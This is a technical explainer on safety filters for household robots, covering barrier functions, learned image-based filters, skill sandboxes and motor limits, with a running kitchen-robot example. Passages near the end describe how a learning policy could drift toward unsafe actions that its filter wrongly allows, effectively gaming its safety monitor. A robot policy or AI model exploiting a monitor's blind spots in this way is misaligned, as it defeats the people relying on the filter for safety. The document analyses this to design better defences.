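The team tested the filter on a real Unitree H1 humanoid robot, using a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning that already discouraged some violations. Without the filter, the robot violated its limits 10.04 times per second. The better of two versions of the filter reduced this to 0.80. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer torque violations. Joint-speed violations fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second, and the other version of the filter raised them to 1.32.

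In simulation, both versions eliminated violations in the same test. The difference probably comes from errors in the model of the real robot, which weighed over 8 kilograms more than its official description. The team corrected the model as well as they could and added an estimator for forces that the model doesn't explain. They also proved that if some error remains, the robot may go slightly past its limits, and the possible overshoot grows with the error.

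These limits protect the machine and don't cover people nearby, so a humanoid can stay within all its joint limits and still fall on a child. When the team commanded high walking speeds in simulation, the filtered robot kept every joint within bounds but fell over in every trial, typically after about three seconds.

An assistant robot's weight changes every time it picks something up, and this can change how far it travels before stopping. A hand moving at 0.8 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 0.8²/(2·4) = 0.08 metres to stop. If a heavy pot halves the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the hand needs 0.16 metres. A filter that starts braking at the last point that is safe for an empty hand would therefore let the loaded hand overshoot a 0.3-metre limit by 0.08 metres and stop 0.22 metres from the person.

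The cap v ≤ 2h is easier to obey because it starts slowing the hand at a margin of 40 centimetres and never requires braking harder than α·v, or 1.6 metres per second squared. With α = 10, the value AEGIS uses, the same hand would have to brake at 8 metres per second squared, which it can't do even when empty.

Always assuming the heaviest load would make the robot move slowly even with an empty hand. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the filter estimate the current conditions. The filter holds a large set of candidate models, each with a different load, wind or friction. At every step, it checks how well each model would have predicted the last few movements. It selects the best model, or all those within a chosen tolerance of the best, and permits only movements that meet the barrier condition under every selected model.

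Suppose the kitchen robot's loaded hand can brake at 4 metres per second squared according to one model and at 2 according to another. The hand brakes as hard as it can from 0.8 metres per second. After a twentieth of a second, its predicted speed is 0.6 metres per second under the first model and 0.7 under the second. If the sensors measure 0.69, the filter can drop the first model after the hand has travelled less than 4 centimetres. Lifting the pot, preferably away from people, would provide similar evidence earlier.

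AL-Sunni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that weighed 30 per cent more than its standard model assumed and had to fly through five gates while the wind kept reversing. The drone reached the goal without a collision from all 26 starting points. Three other adaptive filters had success rates between 62 and 88 per cent. With a filter built for the worst case, the drone never broke a limit, but it never reached the goal because it flew out of the test area. Ranking 11,341 models took about a millisecond. Widening the tolerance increased the drone's typical closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres.

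When a small real drone flew past an obstacle in a fan's wind, the adaptive filter kept it within the limit in all eight flights, while a filter with a fixed model broke the limit in six of eight. The team also tested a race car, but did not test a robot arm or any robot near people. The guarantee holds only if at least one of the models is as pessimistic as the real conditions warrant and the filter does not discard that model. Engineers still have to choose the tolerance by experiment.

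### When no movement is permitted

If a robot's motors follow velocity commands at once and nothing around it moves, standing still satisfies every limit the robot hasn't already broken. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) points out that standing still may not satisfy the limits when something else is moving. Suppose one person walks towards the robot's hand from the left at 0.5 metres per second, with 5 centimetres of margin remaining. With α = 2, the hand must move right at 0.4 metres per second or faster. But a second person is standing on the right with 10 centimetres of margin, so the hand may move right at no more than 0.2 metres per second. If the hand can't escape upwards or backwards either, the quadratic program has no solution.

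Limited braking causes the same problem. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) describes a vehicle that has left its safe set because it is moving too fast for maximum braking to prevent a violation. Raising the filter's rate α made the program solvable again, but only briefly, so the remedies have to come earlier. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) recommends applying the limits from farther away, reducing speed or raising the robot's maximum acceleration.

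A maker still has to decide what the robot does when the program fails, and published filters differ widely on this. Agarwal's filter sends the policy's original movement to the motors, which removes the protection when the robot most needs it. AL-Sunni and colleagues did the same in their drone simulations, and every collision they observed with the other adaptive filters followed such a failure. KNOWS makes an emergency stop, which suits an arm on a table better than a walking robot that has to keep its balance. Muraccioli and colleagues simulated the humanoid on rough ground, where its program failed in about 5 to 11 per cent of cases. They tried either damping the joints or returning to the policy with capped torques, and neither was clearly better.

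Another approach is to let the filter break a limit by the smallest possible amount. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), about a robot that balances on a ball, adds a slack variable to each barrier condition and a heavy penalty for using it. The program then always has a solution, and any slack above zero means the robot couldn't meet a limit. If the solver fails, the robot continues with its previous plan. For the kitchen robot, the penalty should be larger for coming too close to a face than for tilting a cup of cold water too far, so that the robot breaks the less serious limit when it can't meet both. None of these fallbacks extends the mathematical guarantee to cases where the original program has no solution.

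### Safe but stuck

A filter can also keep the robot within every limit but prevent it from finishing its task. If a person stands directly between the hand and the cup, the policy keeps outputting a movement straight ahead and the filter keeps removing it. The hand stops near the 0.3-metre limit because neither component steers it around the person. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes such deadlocks as a general weakness of these filters, which guarantee safety but not progress. With stationary obstacles, Agarwal's filter raised the share of attempts that were safe but unfinished from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent.

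The main remedy is to look further ahead than the next movement. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, do this while the VLA is still generating its chunk. π0.5 starts from random numbers and turns them into ten movements over ten rounds of refinement, a process called flow matching. After each round, the software adds up the movements to predict the gripper's path and requires

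hⱼ ≥ (1 − γ)·hⱼ₋₁

at every point *j* on that path. With γ = 0.9, each movement may use up at most 90 per cent of the remaining margin. If the path fails, the software finds the smallest change to the whole chunk that fixes it and passes the result to the next round. The network can then adapt the rest of the movement to the detour.

On SafeLIBERO, the method avoided obstacles in 82.8 per cent of attempts and completed the task in 81.6 per cent, compared with 77.9 and 68.1 per cent for the version of AEGIS that doesn't turn the gripper. On the longest tasks, success rose from 43.8 to 76.8 per cent. The comparison favours the newer method, because English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator while AEGIS had to find them with cameras. Attempts took about 14 per cent more steps, and the method protects only the gripper.

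The robot then carries out the whole chunk, which takes half a second at the benchmark's 20 movements per second. Nothing in the published procedure would react to a child who appears during that time. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) combines two filters on legged robots. A predictive filter plans a safe path, and a faster filter then checks each velocity command. A similar second check would suit chunks that the first method has already corrected.

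### What a policy update can change

The margin is guaranteed never to reach zero if the robot starts within its limits, *h* reflects the real distances, the robot moves as the model predicts, the filter acts often enough, and a permitted movement exists at every step. The barrier condition applies to whatever movement the motors receive, so the guarantee is the same for the old policy π and the updated policy π′, as long as these assumptions hold for both.

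In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) trained a general-purpose policy called Octo to play air hockey on a real arm, then tested five versions saved during training, with and without a safety layer. The layer converted each requested movement into one that respected limits on the joints and on contact with the table. None of the five versions broke a limit with the layer, but without it violations increased as training went on, even though all the demonstrations were safe. The layer relied on an exact description of the table and the arm's dynamics, and no robot maker has an equally exact description of a customer's kitchen.

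Agarwal's results support the same conclusion under less ideal conditions. When π0.5's calculations were simplified to make it faster, the rate of collisions with a moving hazard was still about 23 per cent with the filter on, although task success fell by 4 points.

An update can still undermine the assumptions by changing where the robot goes, how fast it moves and what it picks up. When the child stepped out 60 centimetres in front of the kitchen robot, the unfiltered robot hit the child at 0.9 metres per second. A filter that checks every twentieth of a second can interrupt the half-second chunk. At one metre per second, the robot then travels 5 centimetres before it starts to brake and another 50 while braking, so it stops 5 centimetres short of the child. It has broken the 0.3-metre limit but hasn't hurt anyone.

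Suppose that after the next update the robot cuts the corner more closely, so its cameras first see the child at 40 centimetres. With the same filter and brakes, the robot hits the child at about 0.55 metres per second. To prevent this, the filter has to treat the hidden space behind the counter as if someone might step out of it. To stop 0.3 metres short of a child first seen at 40 centimetres, the robot can travel no faster than 0.4 metres per second. If the filter calculates this cap from what the cameras can see at each moment, it will also slow the robot under a later policy that takes the corner even more tightly.

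## Action filters learned from images, and how filter and policy affect each other

The filters described so far start from a distance that an engineer can write down, such as the gap between the robot's hand and a person. Many household accidents have no such distance. When the kitchen robot carries an open bag of sweets, for example, the bag bends in the gripper and hides its contents from the cameras, so nobody can write a formula for how close the sweets are to falling out. The same is true of a paper bag that may tear, or a mug that may topple nearby plates when the robot pulls it from a crowded cupboard. But anyone can tell from a picture that such an accident has happened, so engineers can train a filter on labelled pictures instead.

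### How a latent safety filter works

The filter uses a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of the robot's movements. An encoder compresses the current camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers *z*, called the latent state. A second part predicts the next latent state *z′* from *z* and a movement *a*. Both parts learn from recordings in which the robot handles objects well, badly and at random.

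People then mark the recorded frames that show a failure, such as sweets on the table. A classifier ℓ(z) learns from these labels to output positive numbers for safe frames and negative numbers for failures.

The classifier detects a spill only once the sweets are on the table. To act earlier, the filter uses the reachability value from constrained training, which is the smallest safety margin the robot will have from then on if it acts as well as it can. The filter calculates this value from latent states, as V(z). One network learns *V*, and another learns a backup movement that keeps *V* as high as possible. Both train on the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't need to cause any spills beyond those already recorded.

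When the robot is working, the filter predicts the *z′* that would follow from the policy's proposed movement. If V(z′) is above a small threshold, the motors receive that movement. Otherwise they receive the backup movement.

### The first experiments

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced this design in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). They first tested it on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because they could calculate the exact answer for comparison. The filter, which worked from images, wrongly classed 0.3 per cent of all states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. In tests from 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, its backup movements prevented a collision in 240. A filter given the car's true position prevented one in 246 of the 250.

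In a simulated toppling task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier marked only the last frame, at step 28, when they had fallen. Across 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36 to 20 per cent and raised safe successes from 64 to 80 per cent. With so few runs, some of that difference could be chance.

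The hardware test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 clean pick-ups and 150 pick-ups that spilled. They tested the filter on a deliberately bad policy, which had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag and therefore lifted the bag by the wrong end. Without the filter, the robot spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With it, the robot spilled in four, and three of those runs lost only one sweet. The filter didn't interfere with a good policy, and it also corrected a human operator who pulled the bag up too sharply.

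The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. The team suspects that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the world model had not learned how they move. This failure matters for household robots because they will often handle unfamiliar packaging.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that the encoder also limits the filter, which can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. If the encoder drops the difference between a full cup and a half-full one, the filter has to treat both alike, and will be too lax with the full cup or too strict with the half-full one.

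### Smaller corrections with LatentCBF

The original filter either leaves a movement alone or replaces it completely. Replacing it can prevent a spill, but can also keep the robot from ever lifting the bag. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) wanted a filter that makes only the smallest correction needed for safety, as control barrier functions do. They found two defects in earlier latent filters that prevent this.

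One defect comes from the classifier. Its output jumps from "safe" to "failed" with little in between, so the value function gives almost every movement the same high score until the last moment. The filter then can't tell a slightly risky movement from a harmless one. The team proved that, under mild conditions,

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}

Here L_V and L_ℓ are the steepest slopes of the value function and of the classifier's margin, γ is the discount factor, and L_f is the largest factor by which one time step can increase the distance between two nearby states. If the margin's slopes are gentle, the value function's slopes must be gentle too. A steep margin caused trouble in the team's experiments, though the formula doesn't prove that it always will.

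The other defect is in the training data. Earlier methods trained the value function on the backup policy's movements, and a cautious backup policy may never grasp the bag. The value function then has little data for scoring the movements the task policy proposes, which are the ones the filter has to check.

LatentCBF fixes the first problem with a penalty on the slope of the margin:

(‖∇ℓ(ẑ)‖ − β)²

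Training keeps the margin's slope near a chosen value β at points *ẑ* on straight lines between safe and failed latent states, so the margin falls gradually without additional labels. To address the second problem, half of the value function's training data comes from the task policy and half from the backup policy.

The filter then accepts any movement *a* that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α·(Q(z, a_backup) − ε)

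*Q* is the value of making a movement in the present state, ε is a small allowance for errors, and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.05, α = 0.85 and a backup movement that scores 0.45, the filter accepts any movement that scores at least 0.39. Finding the accepted movement closest to the policy's request is no longer a quadratic program, so the software scores up to 7,600 candidates and picks the closest one that qualifies. Scoring them takes about 10 milliseconds. If none qualifies, the software uses the backup.

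Nakamura and colleagues tested this on the bag of Skittles with 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Safe but never lifted the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Full replacement by the backup | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Neither LatentCBF nor full replacement spilled in this test, but LatentCBF completed twice as many lifts. With no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could still be nearly one in 20. Safety also depended on the training data. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lift, a version of LatentCBF trained without the task policy's movements behaved erratically and spilled in 20 per cent of trials.

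The team states that LatentCBF can't offer a formal guarantee, because its latent states, predictions and value function are all learned approximations. The barrier condition from the previous section bounds the robot's movement only if *h* reflects the real distance, and nobody can check whether LatentCBF's *Q* reflects the real risk of a spill.

### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A world model can be most misleading where it has the least data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this with a simulated car and a danger zone that never appeared in training. When the world model predicted the car driving into the zone, the next predicted image showed the car safely somewhere else. A value function trained on such predictions learns to rate the zone as safe.

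Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. The measure, *u*, separates ignorance from ordinary randomness. If a block sometimes slips left and sometimes right, and all the networks predict this, *u* stays low. The margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u) }

where κ is a scaling constant and ε is now the highest acceptable disagreement. An unfamiliar prediction therefore counts as a failure even when the classifier sees nothing wrong, and the value function learns to steer away from it in advance.

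In simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the failure rate was 41 per cent without a filter, 30 per cent with the original latent filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. But UNISafe intervened in 38 per cent of time steps, compared with 7 per cent for the original filter, and the share of runs that ended without success or failure rose from 1 to 8 per cent. In a Jenga test on a real arm, the team replayed 50 movement sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe again had fewer failures than the original filter.

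Seo and colleagues choose the threshold ε using recordings they held back from training, so that familiar situations rarely exceed it. This gives a statistical guarantee against false alarms, but doesn't limit how many dangerous situations the filter misses. The predictions can also be wrong in familiar situations.

Two newer designs address prediction errors differently. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the cameras then show, and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adds disturbances to the predictions during training, so that the filter accounts for outcomes worse than the expected one. Comparing predictions with camera images suits a robot that often encounters new objects, but the filter can respond only after the first wrong prediction, which may be too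 late if a bag is already tipping.

### Repairing a filter while the robot moves

If a filter turns out to be slightly wrong, engineers may not have to retrain it from scratch. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, start from an approximate value function *h* and improve it on a grid of states while the robot is running. One of their methods, HJ-Patch, repeats the update

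h ← h + Δ·min{0, ḣ}

where ḣ is how fast *h* would change under the best control and the worst disturbance, and Δ is a time step. Wherever the robot can't stop its margin from shrinking, the method lowers *h*. It updates only states near the edge of the safe set and their neighbours, so small repairs are fast. In an unchanging environment, each round can only reduce the number of states that the filter wrongly treats as safe. A related method, RefineCBF, updates the whole grid and can also enlarge the safe set when space opens up.

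The team tested RefineCBF on a small drone. In one course, a second obstacle was hidden behind the first, and the drone avoided it in all ten flights. In another, a fan blew across a narrow passage, and the drone got through in nine of ten flights. A filter that did not use the new information failed every time in both tests.

These repairs need a known model of the robot's motion. The experiments used at most four state variables and simulated the drone's sensing. A grid with 20 points per variable has 160,000 points in four dimensions, but the latent states in the first simulated filters had 544 dimensions, far too many for such a grid. The method could therefore suit the kitchen robot's wheeled base, which can be described well with four numbers for position, heading and speed, but not its spill filter.

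The robot also isn't protected during the repair, because it may already be in a state that the corrected filter would class as unsafe. After the hidden obstacle appeared, the drone's value function took up to two seconds to settle. At one metre per second, the kitchen robot could travel two metres in that time, so it should slow down as soon as a repair starts.

### One filter for several robot bodies

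A manufacturer that sells several robot models would like to train one filter for all of them, but the same hand movement swings a long arm's elbow differently from a short one's. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives the filter a list of each robot's links, with the position and speed of each link. The backup policy then outputs a change for every joint instead of a path for the hand.

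The filter was trained on four simulated two-armed robots at a time and tested on those four and on a fifth. The task policy did not account for a drinks carton in the robot's way, and the robot hit it in 64.1 per cent of attempts. With the filter, this fell to 39.8 per cent on the robots used in training and to an average of 49.8 per cent on the new ones. But when the Piper robot was the new one, collisions rose from 51.6 to 56 per cent. Task success also fell on the training robots, from 32.2 to 23.7 per cent.

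With the filter, the robots still collided in two of every five attempts, which is far too often for practical use, and the tests did not cover spills or real robots. The full calculation also took 73 milliseconds on the team's graphics card, while the simulated robots needed a new command every 40 milliseconds. The Piper result suggests that a maker should test a shared filter on every robot model before release, since a filter that helps four models can make the fifth worse.

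### When the policy learns behind its filter

A latent filter scores movements accurately only if they resemble its training data. LatentCBF takes half of that data from the task policy and assumes this policy doesn't change while the filter trains. If the policy changes later, the filter has to score movements from a policy it has no data on. The version trained without task-policy data spilled in 20 per cent of trials, which gives an idea of the risk.

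The damage may be smaller after a modest update. The first Skittles filter worked with a human operator and two quite different policies, although all handled the same kind of bag.

Learning can also lead the policy towards actions that the filter wrongly allows. Suppose the kitchen robot's policy has 50 quick ways of lifting a bag, each of which spills a few sweets, and the filter blocks 49 of them. As long as the policy uses all 50 equally often, the filter stops 98 per cent of the bad lifts. The blocked lifts stall and count as failures, while the remaining one gets the bag to the sofa and counts as a success because nobody checks for spilled sweets. A robot that copies its successes will use that lift more and more often, until the filter stops almost none of the bad lifts, even though the filter hasn't changed.

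No one seems to have tested this directly with a latent filter yet, but the block experiment by Seo and colleagues comes close. In it, the original filter's backup policy was trained to maximise predicted safety and ended up proposing unsafe movements whose safety the world model overestimated. A task policy under similar pressure would probably find such errors too.

Even a correct intervention can make the robot fail at its task, because it takes the robot into situations that the policy's training didn't cover. From one of the three starting positions in the LatentCBF trials, the robot never spilled but failed to lift the bag in 60 per cent of attempts. The team attributes some of these failures to corrections that led to such situations. New demonstrations from those situations would help the policy more than making the filter stricter or looser.

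### Requested and executed movements

When a filter changes a movement, the robot has two versions to record, the policy's original command and the filtered one. Suppose the policy outputs a speed of 0.8 metres per second towards a person, the filter reduces it to 0.4, and the errand succeeds. If the training data contains only the original command, training will attribute the success to moving at 0.8, and the policy may become less cautious near people.

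Recording only the executed movement works better for imitation, since the policy then copies the corrected speed. But many reinforcement learning methods need the probability that the policy would choose a movement, and the policy never chose the corrected speed of 0.4. Engineers also can't tell how often the filter changed a movement. The data should therefore contain both the movement the policy chose and the one the filter produced, with a mark showing which one the motors received.

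For each training step, the algorithm in *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) saves the position the policy proposed, the position the filter allowed and the position the robot reached. It also uses the difference between the proposed and allowed positions as a training signal.

### Policies that depend on their filter

CBF-RL trains a policy behind a control barrier function and adds a safety term to the reward. In simplified notation, the term is

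min(∇h·u_policy + α·h, 0) + exp(−‖u_policy − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

where *u_policy* is the requested velocity, *u_safe* is the velocity after filtering, and α is again the rate in the barrier condition. The first part grows more negative the further the request breaks that condition, and the rest penalises any gap between request and correction. If the request already satisfies the condition, the whole term is zero. For the request of 0.8 metres per second that the filter cuts to 0.4, with σ = 0.5, it comes to −0.4 − 0.47, or −0.87. The policy therefore loses reward for the request even though the filter prevented any harm.

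Yang and colleagues compared four ways of training a simulated robot to cross a flat area with obstacles, testing them on over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety reward | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

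The policy trained only behind a filter performed excellently with the filter on, but with it off, it did worse than a policy trained without one. This is probably because the filter turned every dangerous command into a safe movement, so training included no collisions that could teach the policy to stop issuing such commands.

When the robot was tested with the filter off, most of the improvement came from the safety reward. Training with the filter raised success by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. When the team disturbed the robot's motion at random, the gap grew to about four points (91.7 against 87.6 per cent). The filter more clearly helped by preventing collisions during training, which matters much more for a robot that practises in a real home.

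The team also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid this way. Without a filter, the real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high, which the ordinary policy couldn't manage. Yang and colleagues present this as a way to do without a filter after training. But the kitchen robot works near people and should keep its filter, because in the flat simulation the failure rate was 1 per cent with the filter and 7.3 per cent without it. It should also use the safety reward so that it depends on the filter less, because the filter will sometimes miss an obstacle or find no permitted movement, and safety then depends on what the policy requests.

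The safety reward is riskier with a learned filter. In CBF-RL, the simulator provides *h* as an exact distance, so the policy can avoid the penalty only by requesting safer movements. With a latent filter, the reward could also train the policy to exploit the filter's errors by requesting unsafe movements that the filter scores as safe.

### When to retrain them together

A distance filter like the one that keeps the hand away from people doesn't need retraining when the policy changes. But the policy should still train with that filter on and a safety term in the reward. Otherwise, each update could make the policy more dependent on the filter without changing any results measured with the filter on.

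Whether a latent filter needs retraining after a policy update depends partly on its design. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* describes designs in which the planner and the filter share one latent state, and others in which the filter has its own encoder. If they share an encoder, any update that changes it also changes the filter's input, so engineers have to retrain both. With separate encoders, they can leave the filter alone after a small update, provided the new policy stays in familiar situations. They can check this with UNISafe's disagreement measure. If the old policy exceeded the disagreement limit in 2 per cent of time steps and the new one does so in 10, for example, the filter needs data from the new policy.

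The number of interventions is harder to interpret. If it falls after an update, the policy may have become more careful, or it may have learned to get past the filter. To find out which, someone has to count spills without using the filter's classifier, for example by reviewing a sample of recordings.

It is safest to retrain the filter and policy in turns. Engineers can freeze the new policy and refit the filter on its movements, then freeze the filter while the policy practises with it active, and finally test the two together. They should keep the old recordings of spills throughout, because a good filter prevents most new spills and a classifier trained only on recent data would have few failures to learn from.

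The order of the filters matters too. The spill filter's backup movement protects the sweets, and its training recordings may never have included a person. The kitchen robot should therefore pass that movement through the distance filter before sending it to the motors, so that it doesn't swing its arm into a child while trying to save a bag of sweets.

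## Restricting the skills, objects and places open to the robot

An action filter checks how the robot moves but not what it is doing, so it wouldn't stop the robot from gently bringing a child a bottle of bleach. A sandbox limits what the policy can command. For example, the robot can pour a drink only through a pouring skill, which has a fixed list of containers, places, speeds and forces.

In some robots, a language model picks from ready-made skills and fills in a few parameters, such as which cup to use. The model can't command anything that isn't on the list. A VLA has no such list, so the maker has to build the sandbox around it. While the pouring skill runs, software outside the network passes on a movement *a* only if

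a ∈ A(k, u, o, p)

where *k* is the skill, *u* the user, *o* the object and *p* the place. For pouring, *A* might contain only slow movements that keep the hand above the counter. Engineers define *A* before release, and later learning doesn't change it.

A sandbox also makes testing easier. Twenty skills, thirty kinds of object and five rooms give 3,000 combinations, and a maker can rule most of them out. Anything the maker hasn't approved stays forbidden, because nobody could list every dangerous object in every home. A short list of things that are always off limits, such as knives, medicines and the stairs, still helps protect against mistakes in the approvals.

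### A permission record for pouring a drink

A permission record sets out the conditions for using one skill. The kitchen robot's record for pouring might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Field | Setting |
|---|---|
| Skill | Pour a drink, version 4 |
| Who may ask | Registered adults; a child's request needs an adult's confirmation |
| Pour from | Tagged water jug, juice carton or milk bottle, up to 1.5 kg |
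| Temperature | Up to 40 °C |
| Pour into | An empty cup standing on the counter or dining table |
| Rooms | Kitchen and dining area |
| Hand speed | 0.5 m/s, or 0.25 m/s with a person within 1 m |
| Pushing force | 30 N |
| Amount | 250 ml |
| If something goes wrong | Turn the container upright, set it down, withdraw the hand, ask an adult |
| Valid until | The next change to the skill, the policy or the object recogniser |

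Suppose an adult in the kitchen asks for orange juice. The language model turns the request into a structured call to pour a 200-millilitre drink from the juice carton into the glass on the counter. A short program with no learned parts compares this call and the sensor readings with the record. The voice matches a registered adult, the carton has the right tag, its temperature is 6 °C, and the glass is empty, so the program gives the VLA control of the arm for 60 seconds, within the speed and force limits. Once the hand lifts the carton, the joint torques show that it weighs less than 1.5 kilograms. The permission ends when the carton is back on the counter.

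Later, the same adult is on the living-room sofa with the toddler and asks the robot to pour tea into the toddler's cup. The call lists the kettle as the source and a cup in a child's hand as the target. The kettle isn't on the list, its temperature is 92 °C, the cup isn't on a surface, and the living room isn't an approved room. The program rejects the call before the arm moves, and the robot tells the adult why. Rewording the request doesn't change the result, because the program checks only the call and the sensors. This check works even if the model can't refuse dangerous requests, though a model that can would add another layer of protection.

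The owner should be able to tighten any of these settings. Only the maker should be able to raise the limits on speed, force and temperature, and only after testing.

### Limits in the motors and the hardware

Speed and force caps are most reliable in the motor controllers, which set the current to each joint, because a fault in the policy can't remove them there. A force cap is harder to set than a speed cap. A joint that pushes through a hand at distance *r* needs a torque of

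τ = F·r

With the hand 0.3 metres from the shoulder, a 30 N push takes 9 newton metres of torque at the shoulder. If the controller always capped the torque at that value, the arm could lift only 15 N when the hand was 0.6 metres away. That is just enough for a full 1.5-kilogram carton, with no torque left to hold up the arm itself. The controller therefore has to recalculate the cap as the arm moves, and allow for the weight of the arm and its load.

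A robot strong enough for housework can exceed the limits for contact with people. *NEO*, 1X's product page for its home robot, lists an arm payload of 18 pounds, or about 8 kilograms. An arm that can hold that much can press with about 80 N, more than the 65 N limit for an adult's face. The page also lists a hand speed of 8 metres per second. If the hand and forearm act like a one-kilogram mass, the spring formula used earlier for the kitchen collision gives about 1,200 N against a small child's chest at that speed. The hand would have to slow to 1.8 metres per second to stay within 280 N. NEO's soft covering would lower these forces. 1X also reports a score below 250 on the head injury criterion, which crash engineers calculate from the acceleration of the head, but doesn't give the test speed.

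The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) reports that a former engineer at Figure AI, another maker of humanoids, alleged in a lawsuit that its robots could fracture a human skull. He says the company fired him for raising this, and his claim is not a published measurement. If he is right, the safety of people near the robot depends entirely on limits that keep its force well below what the motors can deliver.

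A physical interlock can work without software. The maker could wire the arm so it gets full power only while an adult holds down a spring-loaded button. A latch that the gripper can't turn would keep the robot out of the medicine cupboard even if its object recogniser failed.

### What each level of control lets a model do

A sandbox lets a model use high-level skills but gives it no direct control of the motors. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters by giving general-purpose language models several ways to control the same robots.

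| What the model commands | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand movements, one at a time | Simulated arm, LIBERO tasks | 0 to 5.5% of tasks completed |
| Hand movements, with a cursor that identifies objects and their distance | Same arm, ten of the tasks | Claude Mythos Preview rose from 6 to 32% |
| Approval, changes or replacements for movements that a VLA proposes | Same arm | Every model did far better than with hand movements alone |
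| Walking speed and direction, for a trained walking policy | Simulated four-legged robot | Up to 54 of 100 points on eleven navigation tests |
| The joints, directly or through a program the model writes | Simulated humanoid | No model got it to stand up from the floor |

The simulator paused while the models worked out joint commands for the legged robots. In real time, these robots need about 83 commands a second, but the models produced fewer than one every two seconds.

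Access to direct control should be closed even though models have had poor results with it. One extra tool raised a model's success fivefold, and Berman and colleagues expect later models to do better. Direct commands are also harder to check. A program can compare "pour from the juice carton into the glass" with a permission record, but a torque of 11 newton metres at the elbow could be part of almost any action.

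The language model could replace any movement the VLA proposed with one of its own, so the arrangement wasn't a sandbox. On three new tasks that the VLA never completed alone, the strongest models sometimes succeeded. A maker therefore can't rely on a VLA's inability to do something as a limit on the whole system. A stricter interface would allow the language model only to approve a movement or stop the robot. This might also help with familiar tasks, where the VLA did better alone than with any of the language models. Mythos Preview completed fewer of these tasks than two older Claude models because it overrode the VLA too often.

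New skills can start with a permission record marked "simulation only", which keeps them disconnected from the motors. Simulation will miss some problems. When Berman and colleagues moved a navigation test to a real four-legged robot, one model misidentified a table's reflection in a glass door as the table and sent the robot towards the door until someone stopped it. Another model treated a small bin as out of the way because it appeared to the left of a crosshair on the image, and the robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. After simulation, a new skill should therefore run slowly in a room without children, with an adult holding a stop button.

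### What home robots leave to people today

1X's chief executive says its home robot NEO can't pick up things that are too heavy, hot or sharp, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, and owners can close parts of the home to it. 1X's product page doesn't list any forbidden objects. For a chore NEO doesn't know, the owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely. Fortune (2026) gives cleaning the bathroom and vacuuming as examples, and reports that NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. According to OODA Loop, 1X planned deliveries by December 2026 but had not specified which functions would work autonomously at launch.

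The exclusion of hot and sharp things reflects the robot's current abilities. 1X advertises that NEO "learns and unlocks new capabilities", so an update could teach it to lift a hot pan. Unless a separate rule forbids hot objects, the exclusion would disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

Owners can also pilot NEO with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. A restriction that applies only to the learned policy wouldn't cover an owner or a 1X employee at the controls. Their commands should be subject to the same force caps and room limits as the policy's.

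### When the robot needs help

A robot needs help when a task stops making progress or the scene no longer resembles those it was trained on. Software can detect a stall by checking whether the task has advanced, and an unfamiliar scene by measuring how much several networks disagree, as UNISafe does. Touch sensors can give an earlier warning. Figure AI's *Introducing Figure 03* describes fingertip sensors that register three grams of pressure, which the company says lets the control network detect a slip before it happens.

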